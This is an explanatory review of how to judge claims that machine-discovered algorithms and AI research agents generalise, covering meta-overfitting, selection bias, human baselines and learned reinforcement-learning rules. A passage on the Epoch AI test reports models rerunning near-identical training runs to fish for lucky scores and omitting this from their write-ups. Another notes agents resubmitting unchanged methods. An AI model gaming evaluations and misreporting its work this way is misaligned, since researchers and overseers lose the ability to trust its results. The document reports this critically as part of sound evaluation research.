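Elo only measures entrants against each other, so the baseline's rise from 1129 to 1144 means that it beat the agents more often on held-out datasets. It does not show whether the human code itself worked better there. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best agent, fell from 1031 to 998. Under the Elo formula, its expected share of wins against the baseline drops from 36% to 30%.

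This looks like meta-overfitting, but these figures alone are weak evidence for it, because the baseline's two 95% intervals overlap and GPT-OSS 120B moved in the opposite direction. A further experiment makes the case stronger. On most of the tasks with a single editable module, the team kept running each agent until it had three working solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored close to the baseline on the discovery datasets (1049 against 1080) but far below it on the held-out ones (998 against 1153). Its expected share of wins against the baseline fell from 46% to 29%, and crashed programs can't explain the drop because every agent had three working solutions.

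In the main experiment, the agents produced working solutions only 52% to 66% of the time. Some failures were a crude form of meta-overfitting, in which the agent hard-coded the dimensions of the discovery data and the code then broke on data of another shape. The team examined two discovered algorithms that transferred especially well. Neither was the best on the discovery datasets, and the algorithms that were best there generally transferred poorly.

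Goldie and colleagues also found that the pattern of which tasks suit which entrants almost disappears when only the datasets change. They take this as evidence that the tasks are diverse. They may be right, but they ranked only four entrants, so chance could account for much of the change.

An agent's language model may also have seen a dataset in training, even if the dataset is hidden from the agent during the search. The held-out datasets include CIFAR-100 and Space Invaders, which are famous, so the models have probably seen plenty of advice about them. DiscoBench was unpublished when the agents were tested, so they can't have memorised its tasks, but later models might. The team plans a private version with datasets it has not named publicly.

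### The effect of more discovery tasks

The same team used DiscoGen to test whether more varied experience makes a better research agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the instructions for a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent 30 times, each time after seeing the agent's results on a DiscoGen task. Depending on the version of the experiment, the 30 rewrites used 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. This process improves a meta-learner from outside, but it is still a fixed search because the procedure that makes the improvements never changes.

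The researchers then tested the four prompts on DiscoBench. Ten of its domains had been available when the prompts were being rewritten, and four were new. The table gives separate Elo ratings for the datasets the agent could experiment on and the datasets hidden from it.

| Tasks used for rewriting | Familiar domains, discovery | Familiar domains, held-out | New domains, discovery | New domains, held-out |
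|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 979 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 985 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1031 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1005 | 1024 |

The held-out ratings rise with every increase in the number of tasks, while the discovery ratings show no clear pattern. Someone who looked only at the discovery ratings in familiar domains would have chosen the five-task prompt, which was second-worst on held-out datasets.

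In the familiar domains, the 30-task prompt is clearly ahead, with a 95% interval that starts at 1042, while the next-best prompt's ends at 1014. In the new domains, even the intervals for the 1-task and 30-task prompts overlap. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that variety helps, but the evidence is stronger for new tasks in familiar domains than for new domains.

The content of the prompts may explain why. The single task used two games for discovery, Breakout and Freeway, and most of the one-task prompt was about Breakout scores. The 30-task prompt focused on general principles of machine learning and discovery.

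### Five levels of distance

DiscoBench combines near and distant datasets in one rating. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead reports results at five distances. It has six games, two for each of three abilities. Farm (running a farm for profit) and Combat (a card game) mainly require planning. Hero (a text adventure with hidden rules) and Sweepmine (a form of Minesweeper) require reasoning. Minecraft and Astray (a maze) require exploration.

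An agent plays a series of instances of one game and revises its prompts, memory or code after each. The underlying language model stays the same. Xu and colleagues tested three methods: ACE, which maintains a playbook of written advice; AHE, which revises prompts, tools and code; and Hyperagents, which is also free to edit its own improvement procedure. Three methods and six games make 18 pairs. Counting the published scores that went up gives the last column:

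| Level | What the agent faces | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | An instance it has already played | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New instances of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | Another game that needs the same ability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that needs a different ability | 5 of 8 (Hyperagents only) |

No change to an improvement procedure survived to the end of these runs, even with Hyperagents. The results are therefore about agents that improved under a search that was, in practice, fixed.

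To compare games with different scoring, the benchmark reports the share of the available headroom that an agent gained:

$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{s_a - s_b}{s_r - s_b}$$

Here s_b is the average score before refinement, s_a is the average score after it, and s_r is a reference score used as the ceiling. On new Minecraft tasks, Hyperagents raised its agent's score from 0.05 to 0.22. With a ceiling of 1, this closed 0.17 / 0.95 = 17.9% of the gap. The same rise from a starting score of 0.80 would have closed 85%.

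This measure magnifies changes when an agent starts near the ceiling. On replayed Minecraft tasks, AHE's agent fell from 0.903 to 0.728, which the measure records as −179%. The ceiling is also not always the highest possible score. In Farm and Combat, scores compare an agent's plan with one found by a limited search, so a good agent can beat that plan and score above 1. On new Farm instances, the published percentages imply a ceiling of 1.179, which is what Hyperagents scored. Its "100%" therefore means it matched the best score on record, which may be well below perfect play.

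Of the 18 pairs, 16 improved on new instances of the same difficulty, 14 on harder instances, and 9 on other games. More surprisingly, 8 got worse on instances the agent had already played. The reason may partly be that this level compares versions of the agent from a short time apart, while the higher levels compare the first version with the last. Even so, the declines show that a later revision can break something that used to work.

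The ranking of the methods also changed as the test tasks became less like the tasks used for discovery. On new Farm instances, Hyperagents beat AHE by 1.179 to 1.080. On harder Farm instances, AHE led by 1.069 to 0.942, but its agent had scored 1.073 on them before any refinement, so its lead came from its starting harness. The ranking by improvement changed too. Among the agents refined on Farm, the Hyperagents agent gained most on new Farm instances and AHE's got worse, but on Combat AHE's gained most and the Hyperagents agent gained nothing.

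Two tasks can also be "close" in only one direction of transfer. Agents refined on Hero got better at Sweepmine with all three methods, but agents refined on Sweepmine got slightly worse at Hero.

Xu and colleagues also varied the instances that Hyperagents learned from, and variety mostly helped. After refinement on a single Combat instance, its agent scored 0.772 on new instances of the same difficulty and 0.507 on harder ones. After refinement on random instances, it scored 1.433 and 1.314. In Hero, refinement on a single instance led to a slightly higher score than random instances at the same difficulty (0.100 against 0.085) but a much lower one on harder instances (0.017 against 0.082). Mixing difficulty levels in Combat did no better than using random medium instances.

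Minecraft and Astray have only five fixed test tasks each, so their results are especially uncertain. The benchmark's check for duplicates could also miss identical games, because it compares descriptions that include the random seed.

### How much of the gain disappears

The clearest measurements of meta-overfitting come from searches over harnesses. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, compared their own search method with four earlier ones. Every method started from the same harness, used the same frozen language model and could try the same number of candidates. The discovery tasks were 120 pieces of legal work from a benchmark called Harvey LAB. The researchers then tested the final harnesses on 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work. The methods changed the harness but not the search procedure, so these were all fixed searches. The table gives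 the change in score compared with the starting harness:

| Method | Discovery tasks | New tasks, same benchmark | Three other benchmarks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +1.0 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| AHE | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +4.0 |

On new tasks from the same benchmark, the four earlier methods kept most or all of their gains. The problem appeared only on the other benchmarks, so testing on just one of these two kinds of task is not enough. Some of these differences are small and could be noise, but the difference between these methods and RRSI is large.

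RRSI makes it harder for a search to overfit its discovery tasks. It limits how many changes a new version can contain and, before testing a version, rejects any change that includes names or answers from those tasks. It accepts a version that costs more to run only if the score improves enough to justify the cost. When Xia and colleagues removed all these restrictions, the discovery score rose from 90.5 to 92.8 but the average on the other benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 40.3, so the discovery score alone would have made the restrictions look like a mistake.

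Language models graded much of this work, so a harness might have gained by producing the kind of output that such models tend to score highly. But after a search on one engineering benchmark, RRSI also gained 4.3 points on another, Frontier-Eng, which uses simulations and automatic tests for grading.

Other fixed searches have produced gains that were smaller on held-out tasks but did not disappear. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a harness that evolved with GPT-5.4 and then ran, unchanged, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score rose from 68.0% to 76.0% on the discovery tasks and from 70.2% to 73.6% on held-out ones. Less than half of the gain carried over, but the search had not used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mixing the discovery tasks may help further. The search in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch from five benchmarks, so each change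 has to suit all of them, and its tests include five benchmarks not used at that stage.

The form of the design also matters. *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) compares a short machine-discovered program with a learned network for predicting the values of unknown functions. The network needed about a hundred times as much discovery data to match the program. With plentiful data, the network's error was 0.538 on the families of functions used for discovery, and the program's was 0.540. On held-out families, the network's error was 0.632 and the program's was 0.601. This is one comparison, but it fits the prediction that a short formula loses less accuracy on new tasks than a large network does.

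### A checklist for claims of transfer

Many papers don't provide the evidence readers need. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 60% reported results on tasks that weren't used to choose the design, and only 22% evaluated two or more complete reruns of the search on such tasks or in a similar way. An AI assistant did most of the classification. In a random sample that a person also classified, the figures were lower, at 45% and 14%.

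When a paper claims that a machine-made design transfers to new tasks, these are the things to check:

- Which tasks influenced the design? Include any that people used to choose between candidates, set a constant or decide when to stop.
- When did the held-out tasks come in? Ideally, nobody used them until the design was frozen, and nobody changed it afterwards.
- How far are they from the discovery tasks? New tasks from the same benchmark are a much easier test than another benchmark, and the paper should report each distance separately.
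- How much of the gain remains? Compare the gains on discovery and held-out tasks, in raw scores as well as percentages.
- How many held-out tasks are there, and how many are near-copies of each other or of the discovery tasks?
- If a language model wrote the design, could it have seen the held-out tasks, or solutions to them, in its training data?
- Did the researchers repeat the whole search, or only retest one result?
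- Is the claim about the design or about the search? A claim that the search itself has improved needs its own evidence.

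## Making the comparison with human designs fair

A comparison can be unfair even when it uses held-out tasks. A machine-made design can win because the researchers chose a weak human design and barely tuned it, or because they tried so many candidates that one scored well by chance. In either case, the search may have found nothing better than existing human designs.

### Choosing and tuning the human baseline

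The human design should be the best one available for the task. AutoML-Zero's best program beat a two-layer network, which was not the best available. Even a record can be easy to beat if few people have tried. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a race to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible on one graphics processor (GPU). Its authors chose the race partly because people had put some effort into it, but not a great deal.

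A similar race for small language models has a stronger human record, built up by dozens of people over months. Contestants change the optimiser so that the model reaches a set error in fewer training steps. Build Fast with AI's news roundup *ai news today august 24 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the shared starting point and the human record. Compared only with the starting point, the same result would have looked like a clear win for the machine.

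Both designs also need the same amount of tuning. Bello and colleagues' search tried seven learning rates for every candidate rule. If researchers then compare the chosen rule with Adam at a single default learning rate, some of the rule's lead may come from the tuning. In a fair test, researchers try the same number of settings for each optimiser, on the same tasks, and report that number. If a machine-made design is attractive mainly because it needs no tuning, they can compare the two designs first untuned and then tuned. Tuning both can change the result, as it did for VeLO, a learned optimiser that lost its claimed advantage when other researchers tested it against well-tuned rivals.

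Whether to count the compute used by the search depends on the decision being made. Someone who only wants a good optimiser can ignore it, just as comparisons with Adam leave out the decades of research behind it. Someone deciding whether to run a search should count all of it, including the compute used on failed candidates. Suppose a search uses as much compute as 1,000 ordinary training runs, and the optimiser it finds reduces the compute for each later run by 5%. It would take 20,000 later runs to save as much compute as the search used. Someone making this decision should also compare the search with what people or a simpler search could achieve on the same budget.

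### The error from picking a winner

Suppose a search tries 100 candidates that are all exactly as good as the human baseline, whose score we know precisely. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each candidate's measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. As in the earlier example of 99 equal candidates, the best one will appear to beat the baseline by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.05, but its expected gain on a fresh test is zero.

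Real candidates differ in quality. If the candidates' true quality varies around the baseline and the errors are independent of it, then:

$$\text{apparent gain} \approx k\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}}$$

$$\text{real gain} \approx \text{apparent gain} \times \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

- σ_q is the standard deviation of true quality.
- σ_e is the standard deviation of the error in a single run.
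- n is the number of runs per candidate.
- k is the expected lead of the highest score over the average score, in standard deviations. For 100 candidates with normally distributed scores it is about 2.51.

With σ_q = 0.01, σ_e = 0.02 and one run each, the winner appears about 0.056 better than the baseline. Only a fifth of that, about 0.011, is real. Repeated runs make the winner's score more honest and also help the search pick a better candidate:

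| Runs per candidate | Total runs | Apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.056 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 0.028 | 0.022 |

Researchers can get most of this benefit with fewer runs. They can run all 100 candidates once, give the top ten another ten runs each, and choose the winner from the new runs. This takes 200 runs and yields a real gain of about 0.019, slightly more than the gain from 400 runs spread evenly. The winner's average in the second round is still a little too high because it is the best of ten, so the published figure should come from a third set of runs that were not used to make any choice.

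That final test needs more than a few random seeds. With three runs each of the winner and the baseline, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.016, which is larger than the 0.011 gain from the single-run search. With about 26 runs of each, a gain of that size would be twice its standard error.

New seeds also can't remove luck that comes from the choice of tasks. If all 100 candidates face the same ten tasks, one that happens to suit those tasks will keep its advantage in every rerun. Researchers need to test it on new tasks to find out whether the advantage carries over.

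A lucky score does more damage when a search builds on its last winner. Suppose the baseline's true score is 0.70, and an equally good candidate replaces it by scoring 0.75 through luck. A later candidate with a true score of 0.72 is a real improvement, but it has only about a 7% chance of beating 0.75 in one run. The search also produces variations on the false winner, and these variations keep any useless or harmful change it contained.

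A search can reduce this problem by rerunning the current winner alongside each challenger. With eight runs of each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.01. If the search then accepts any lead above 0.01, it will keep 84% of challengers that are really 0.02 better and 16% of those that are no better. Accepting a change by mistake matters even more in systems that rewrite their own code, such as AIDE², because the change can affect how the system searches for the next one.

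### Random search as a control

Neural architecture search shows how a missing control can make results misleading. After the early successes of 2016 and 2017, researchers kept reporting better accuracy from new search methods on the same few datasets. But a good final network doesn't show that the search method was good, because people had filled the search spaces with parts that already worked well, and almost any combination of them might have done nearly as well.

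In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested random search, which draws designs from the search space without learning from earlier results. With a rule for stopping unpromising training runs early, it did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method, on both image classification and next-word prediction. In a second version, all the candidate designs shared one set of weights, so they didn't each need training from scratch. This version got the best result of any architecture search up to then on next-word prediction.

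Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2020), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods on five datasets with the average of randomly drawn architectures, using the same training procedure for both:

$$\text{relative improvement} = 100 \times \frac{A_{\text{search}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{random}}}$$

Many of the search methods struggled to find networks more accurate than the average random network from the same search space. In one popular search space, training tricks such as extra distortions of the training images affected accuracy more than the choice of architecture did. The networks were also so close in accuracy that a different random seed could change their ranking.

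All these search procedures were fixed. Many of the networks they found were good, but much of the credit belonged to the people who wrote the search space and the training recipe. To separate these contributions, researchers can run random search in the same space with the same budget, which shows how much the search method adds. They can also train the human design with the new recipe to see how much the architecture adds.

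### The study of 10,469 agent-run experiments

Language-model agents now run searches of this kind, and these searches need the same controls. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments that two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran over 27 days. The agents followed a fixed search procedure to find a system that recognises collisions in dashcam videos. They could combine six pretrained networks for processing the video with various other components and training settings, which gave 108,000 possible combinations, not counting the continuous settings.

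Li compares the best average precision that the agents and random search each reached after 50 experiments. Average precision is 1 when a system ranks every real collision above every harmless clip. The agents reached 0.985 and random search 0.965. However, the agents' 50 experiments came after nearly 7,500 earlier ones, from which they had already learned much about what worked. Bugs affected most of the earlier runs, but those runs still used computing time and informed the agents. Random search started from nothing and had 172 runs in total. The comparison therefore leaves out most of the agents' search.

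Random picks from the configurations the agents proposed after the last bug fix reached 0.988 in 50 tries, slightly more than the agents themselves reached. This suggests that the agents helped by proposing good candidates, and that the order in which they tried them added little.

Li also found that the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, and argues that the agents were therefore doing real architecture search rather than adjusting settings. In a sample with equal numbers of each architecture, it explained 50%. Both figures reflect the search space more than the agents' skill. One video-reading network, V-JEPA 2, was far better than the others, and all of the top 100 experiments used it. Random search picks it about once in six tries, so the chance of missing it in 50 tries is about one in 9,000, and the best random configurations used it too.

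The exact size of the agents' lead is also uncertain. Li gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole campaign, which conflicts with scores of 0.985 after 50 experiments. People also had to find and fix bugs that silently misconfigured about 8,975 experiments, so the agents did not run the project alone.

Other agents have done worse against simple methods. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an agent could change anything in a short training script. Its edits behaved like adjustments to numerical settings, and it lost to CMA-ES and TPE, two older automatic methods for tuning such settings.

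### Agents against existing research code

AI4AI-Bench compares agents' code with human code. In each of its ten tasks, an agent gets the code of a research project and four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm. Chi and colleagues then run the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the resulting model with a test the agent could not use. The baseline is the project's original code, run and scored the same way. The agents are fixed searches, as in all the contests below.

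A score of 0 means that the model knows nothing useful, 0.1 matches the original code, and 1 is perfect. For a result x that beats the baseline b, where x* is the perfect result:

$$\text{score} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{x - b}{x^* - b}$$

The average score over 290 attempts by six systems was 0.166, about 7% of the way from the original code's score to a perfect score. The best system, based on Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, or 17% of the way. In 124 attempts, the agent made the project worse or produced no usable model.

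Two tasks account for much of the average gain, which is about 0.12 without them. In one, a language model had to learn a multi-step puzzle by reinforcement learning, but the submissions with perfect scores trained it on optimal solutions instead. In the other, the original code shrinks a language model by removing weights in a single pass. One of the best submissions added two rounds of further training. The rules allowed this, but the original code used little of the same time limit, so some of the gain came from extra computation.

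The improvements could still be useful to someone who wants better models from these projects. But the baseline is existing code rather than an expert's attempt at the same task, so the results don't show that agents outperform human experts, and Chi and colleagues don't claim that they do. The benchmark also scores each new algorithm on the project it was written for, so it provides little evidence about generalisation.

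### Agents against a finished human method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI used a stronger human design for comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new technique for post-training, the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method that trains a model on lessons from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

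Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting baseline, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores at similar training times, the share fell to 15%. The method also seems to copy earlier ones. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exploited the error from picking a winner by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The researchers excluded these gains, but someone who relied on the write-ups would have been misled.

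Two newer models were also tested. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. The SDPO paper was probably in both models' training data, so their results can't show whether they could have invented it. Neither matched the original SDPO, which suggests that implementing a good idea was still difficult for them.

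SDPO is a demanding baseline because it worked well enough to publish, while many other human ideas presumably failed and were never published. It is a fair baseline for judging whether an agent can match a successful research project, but too hard for judging whether an agent does as well as a typical researcher in the same time.

### Agents against first ideas from researchers

Agents did much better in Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that would make small language models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and scoring their methods on three to five benchmarks. Training a model with a new method took about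 30 minutes on one GPU.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model's general abilities had not suffered. An agent whose method failed this check could try again. The team therefore sees the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest.

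Choosing the best score also favours the agents. Their result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the human result is the best of about four ideas, each averaged over three seeds. If all the methods were equally good, luck alone would raise the agents' best score by about 2.6 standard deviations of the error in a single run, and the humans' by about 0.6. Some agents also resubmitted unchanged methods to try for a better score. The team found 26 such cases among 1,601 submissions and excluded them.

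Luck can't easily explain the whole result, though. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents' methods generalise to new tests of the same failure, but weaker evidence that they are better than what the 28 researchers could have produced with the same chance to experiment.

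Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each. That is less than the $1,200 a researcher costs for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour. Neither figure includes GPUs, and the agents needed many more training runs. People also chose the benchmarks, which gave the agents a clear target.

Starting from human ideas did not help much either. The team gave each of 30 new runs one human idea, and these runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

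### Why the results differ

The tasks explain much of the difference between these contests. A quick, clear score lets an agent make up for weak ideas by trying many of them. The agents working on bad behaviour could try a method in half an hour and use its score to improve the next one, while their human rivals had no such feedback. In the Epoch AI test, experiments were expensive, and the comparison was with a method that people had already developed and tested.

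*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well people and models design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and gives both sides feedback. A fixed coding agent carries out the experiments, so programming skill should matter little. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The baseline for each problem is the best attempt by an expert. There were 24 experts in all, with at least two per problem.

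The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the experts with less than half as much computation (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks, and the ratio is probably somewhat too high because Opus 5.5 was the best of 20 models. This is still the strongest of these results in favor of machine design, because the human baseline is also a selected winner and the experts could learn from their experiments.

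The choice of measure still affects how fast models seem to be improving. The leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by the computation they save. Their performance has doubled only about every 14.6 months when measured by their final scores, with no recent acceleration.

TasteVal also gives every contestant a fixed problem and a score to aim for. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies without such a target. Agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and its authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results.

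## Judging learned rules for reinforcement learning

The agents in those contests mostly worked on one known problem at a time. A search for a reinforcement-learning rule has a wider aim, because a good rule should be able to train many kinds of agent in many environments. All the searches in this section follow a fixed procedure. The most ambitious is DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025. One of its rules beat the best human-designed rules on the Atari games used to discover it, and also did well on games not used in the search. People outside DeepMind have since had more mixed results.

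### How a search discovers a rule

In reinforcement learning, a reward may come long after the action that earned it. Most hand-designed rules handle this with a value function, a prediction of how much reward is still to come. They usually train it by bootstrapping, or correcting an earlier prediction with a later one. In these rules, people chose both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the prediction.

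DiscoRL leaves much of this to the search. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) gave each agent extra outputs with no preset meaning, alongside its policy. A second network, the meta-network, reads a short stretch of the agent's experience, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and whether the episode ended. It then produces targets, and the agent adjusts its parameters θ to bring its outputs closer to them. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the inner loop's error in simplified form:

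$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{aux}} + \sum_{u \in \{\pi,\, y,\, z\}} D(\hat{u}, u_\theta)\Big]$$

- u stands in turn for π, the agent's policy, and for y and z, the outputs with no preset meaning. y depends on what the agent observes, and z also depends on the action.
- u_θ is the agent's own output, and û is the meta-network's target for it.
- D measures how far an output is from its target, and 𝔼 is the average over the agent's experience.
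- L_aux covers two outputs whose meaning people did fix: the value of each action and an extra prediction about the policy.

The meta-network starts with random parameters η, so its first targets are useless. The outer loop improves them by following a meta-gradient, which estimates how a small change to η would affect the return J, the total reward that agents collect after learning:

$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)(\nabla_\theta J(\theta))\big]$$

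The first factor is the effect of the rule on the agent's parameters, and the second is the effect of those parameters on the return. Suppose an agent has a single parameter θ, and each update moves it a tenth of the way towards a target η. Raising η by 1 raises the updated θ by 0.1. If the return rises by 2 for each unit increase in θ, the meta-gradient is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the outer loop raises η.

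DiscoRL does this calculation through a window of updates and averages the results over many agents in different environments. The window has to be much shorter than an agent's full training, which biases the search towards rules that help quickly. After the search, the researchers freeze η and use the rule to train new agents from scratch.

### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier version of this idea, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), whose discovery tasks were 15 much simpler toy environments. Ten were small grid worlds in which the agent collects objects, and five were chains of choices in which the first action determines a reward at the end.

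LPG never receives the agent's observations or its list of possible actions, so people can use it in environments that look nothing like a grid. It also learned its own use for a list of 30 predictions. The team later showed that a small network could recover the ordinary value function from these predictions almost perfectly, along with values for shorter time horizons. A version of LPG with a human-designed value function did much worse on the discovery tasks, so learning what to predict helped on those tasks.

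LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-designed rule, on most of the toy environments. On Atari it scored lower than A2C overall, although its agents exceeded human scores on 14 games. It beat A2C on a few games, such as Tutankham, but learned slowly on Breakout and settled on a poor policy in Yars' Revenge. People also had to choose settings such as the learning rate for the Atari games, as they do for hand-designed rules.

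The learned rule transferred from toy environments to Atari games, which are very different. As Oh and colleagues added toy environments to the discovery process, agents trained with the resulting rule beat human scores on more Atari games. Adding chains with delayed rewards was especially helpful.

### Learned Policy Optimisation

Instead of searching for an entire rule, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, searched for one part of PPO. They worked within a family of rules called mirror learning. Leaving out some details, each update in this family chooses the new policy as follows:

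$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,rA - f(r, A)\,\big]$$

Here r is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the current one, and A is the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the policy's average. The drift function f penalises changes to the policy. It must never be negative, and it must be zero and flat at r = 1, where the action's probability has not changed. If f meets these conditions and the updates are exact, the policy provably never gets worse and eventually becomes optimal. Real training only approximates exact updates, using limited data and a few gradient steps.

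PPO belongs to this family. With its usual setting, it encourages the agent to make a good action up to 20% more likely in one round. Beyond that, the penalty cancels any further benefit. Lu and colleagues added a small neural network to PPO's drift function and evolved the network's parameters. If PPO had been the best possible choice, the network could have learned to add nothing.

The search used a single task, controlling a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, and took two days on four GPUs. It produced Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), which beat PPO on most of the robot tasks tested. LPO used PPO's settings for each task without retuning, and these differed from the settings in the search. This is evidence of generalisation and robustness, though most of the new tasks were robots in the same simulator. Lu and colleagues also warn that LPO may be fitted to details of that simulator's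 version of PPO.

They then wrote a short formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO), that imitates LPO's main features:

$$f(r,A) = \begin{cases} \max\big(0,\ (r-1)A - 2\tanh\frac{(r-1)A}{2}\big) & A \ge 0 \\[4pt] \max\big(0,\ A\log r - 0.6\tanh\frac{A\log r}{0.6}\big) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

For a good action with A = 1, PPO's incentive drops to zero at r = 1.2, while DPO keeps 94% of the incentive at r = 1.5 and 42% at r = 3. When a bad action with A = −1 has already halved in probability, DPO raises its probability slightly, so agents keep trying actions that look poor at first. DPO performed as well as LPO, so these two features seem to account for most of the improvement.

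The team also evolved a drift function called LPO-Zero from scratch, without starting from PPO. The search used several robot tasks and ran for two days on 350 machines with one accelerator each. LPO-Zero learned some PPO-like behaviour but performed far below LPO. Its performance was still rising when the search stopped, so longer training might have helped.

### DiscoRL's results

DiscoRL returned to searching for a nearly complete rule, with much harder discovery tasks. The first version, Disco57, was discovered on the 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, it scored 13.86 on those games, above all the published human-designed rules in the comparison. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. Disco57 also needed less running time than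 MuZero, a human-designed system that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan.

The Atari result is a score on the discovery tasks, so it isn't evidence of generalisation. It isn't a one-sided contest either, since people also spent years developing their rules on Atari. The tests on other benchmarks are more informative:

- **ProcGen** is a set of 16 games whose levels change from one episode to the next. Disco57 beat the existing published methods. This is its clearest win on held-out tasks.
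- **Crafter** is a survival game. Disco57 was competitive with other methods but not clearly ahead.
- **NetHack** is a very long dungeon game. Disco57 reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition, without special rewards or subtasks designed for the game.

Oh and colleagues also tested Disco57 on DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. For the second version, Disco103, they added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the discovery tasks, for a total of 103. Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on all the other benchmarks in the paper's main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero's record on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban were still held out, but any gain on ProcGen or DMLab-30 was on tasks used to discover the rule.

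The rules also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more training data than the agents used in the search. This kind of robustness is useful because people can run the search on smaller agents than the ones they eventually want to train.

The searches took a lot of computation. Finding Disco57 took 1,024 TPU cores (specialised AI processors) running for 64 hours, or about 66,000 core-hours. Finding Disco103 took 2,048 cores running for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. The best Atari rule appeared after roughly 600 million steps per game, about as many as in three ordinary training runs. Google DeepMind has released the code and Disco103, so other people can use the rule without repeating the search.

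The evidence is strongest for video games with a fixed list of actions. It doesn't show that the rules would work as well for robots, whose joints can move by any amount. People still designed the agents' networks, the form of the error and the outer loop.

### Variety of environments

Disco103's higher scores fit the prediction that more varied discovery tasks lead to a more general rule. But the second search also used almost twice as many core-hours and 206 agents instead of 128, which may explain part of the improvement. The added environments may also have helped because they were similar to the held-out ones. For example, ProcGen, which was added, generates new levels, as do the held-out Crafter and NetHack.

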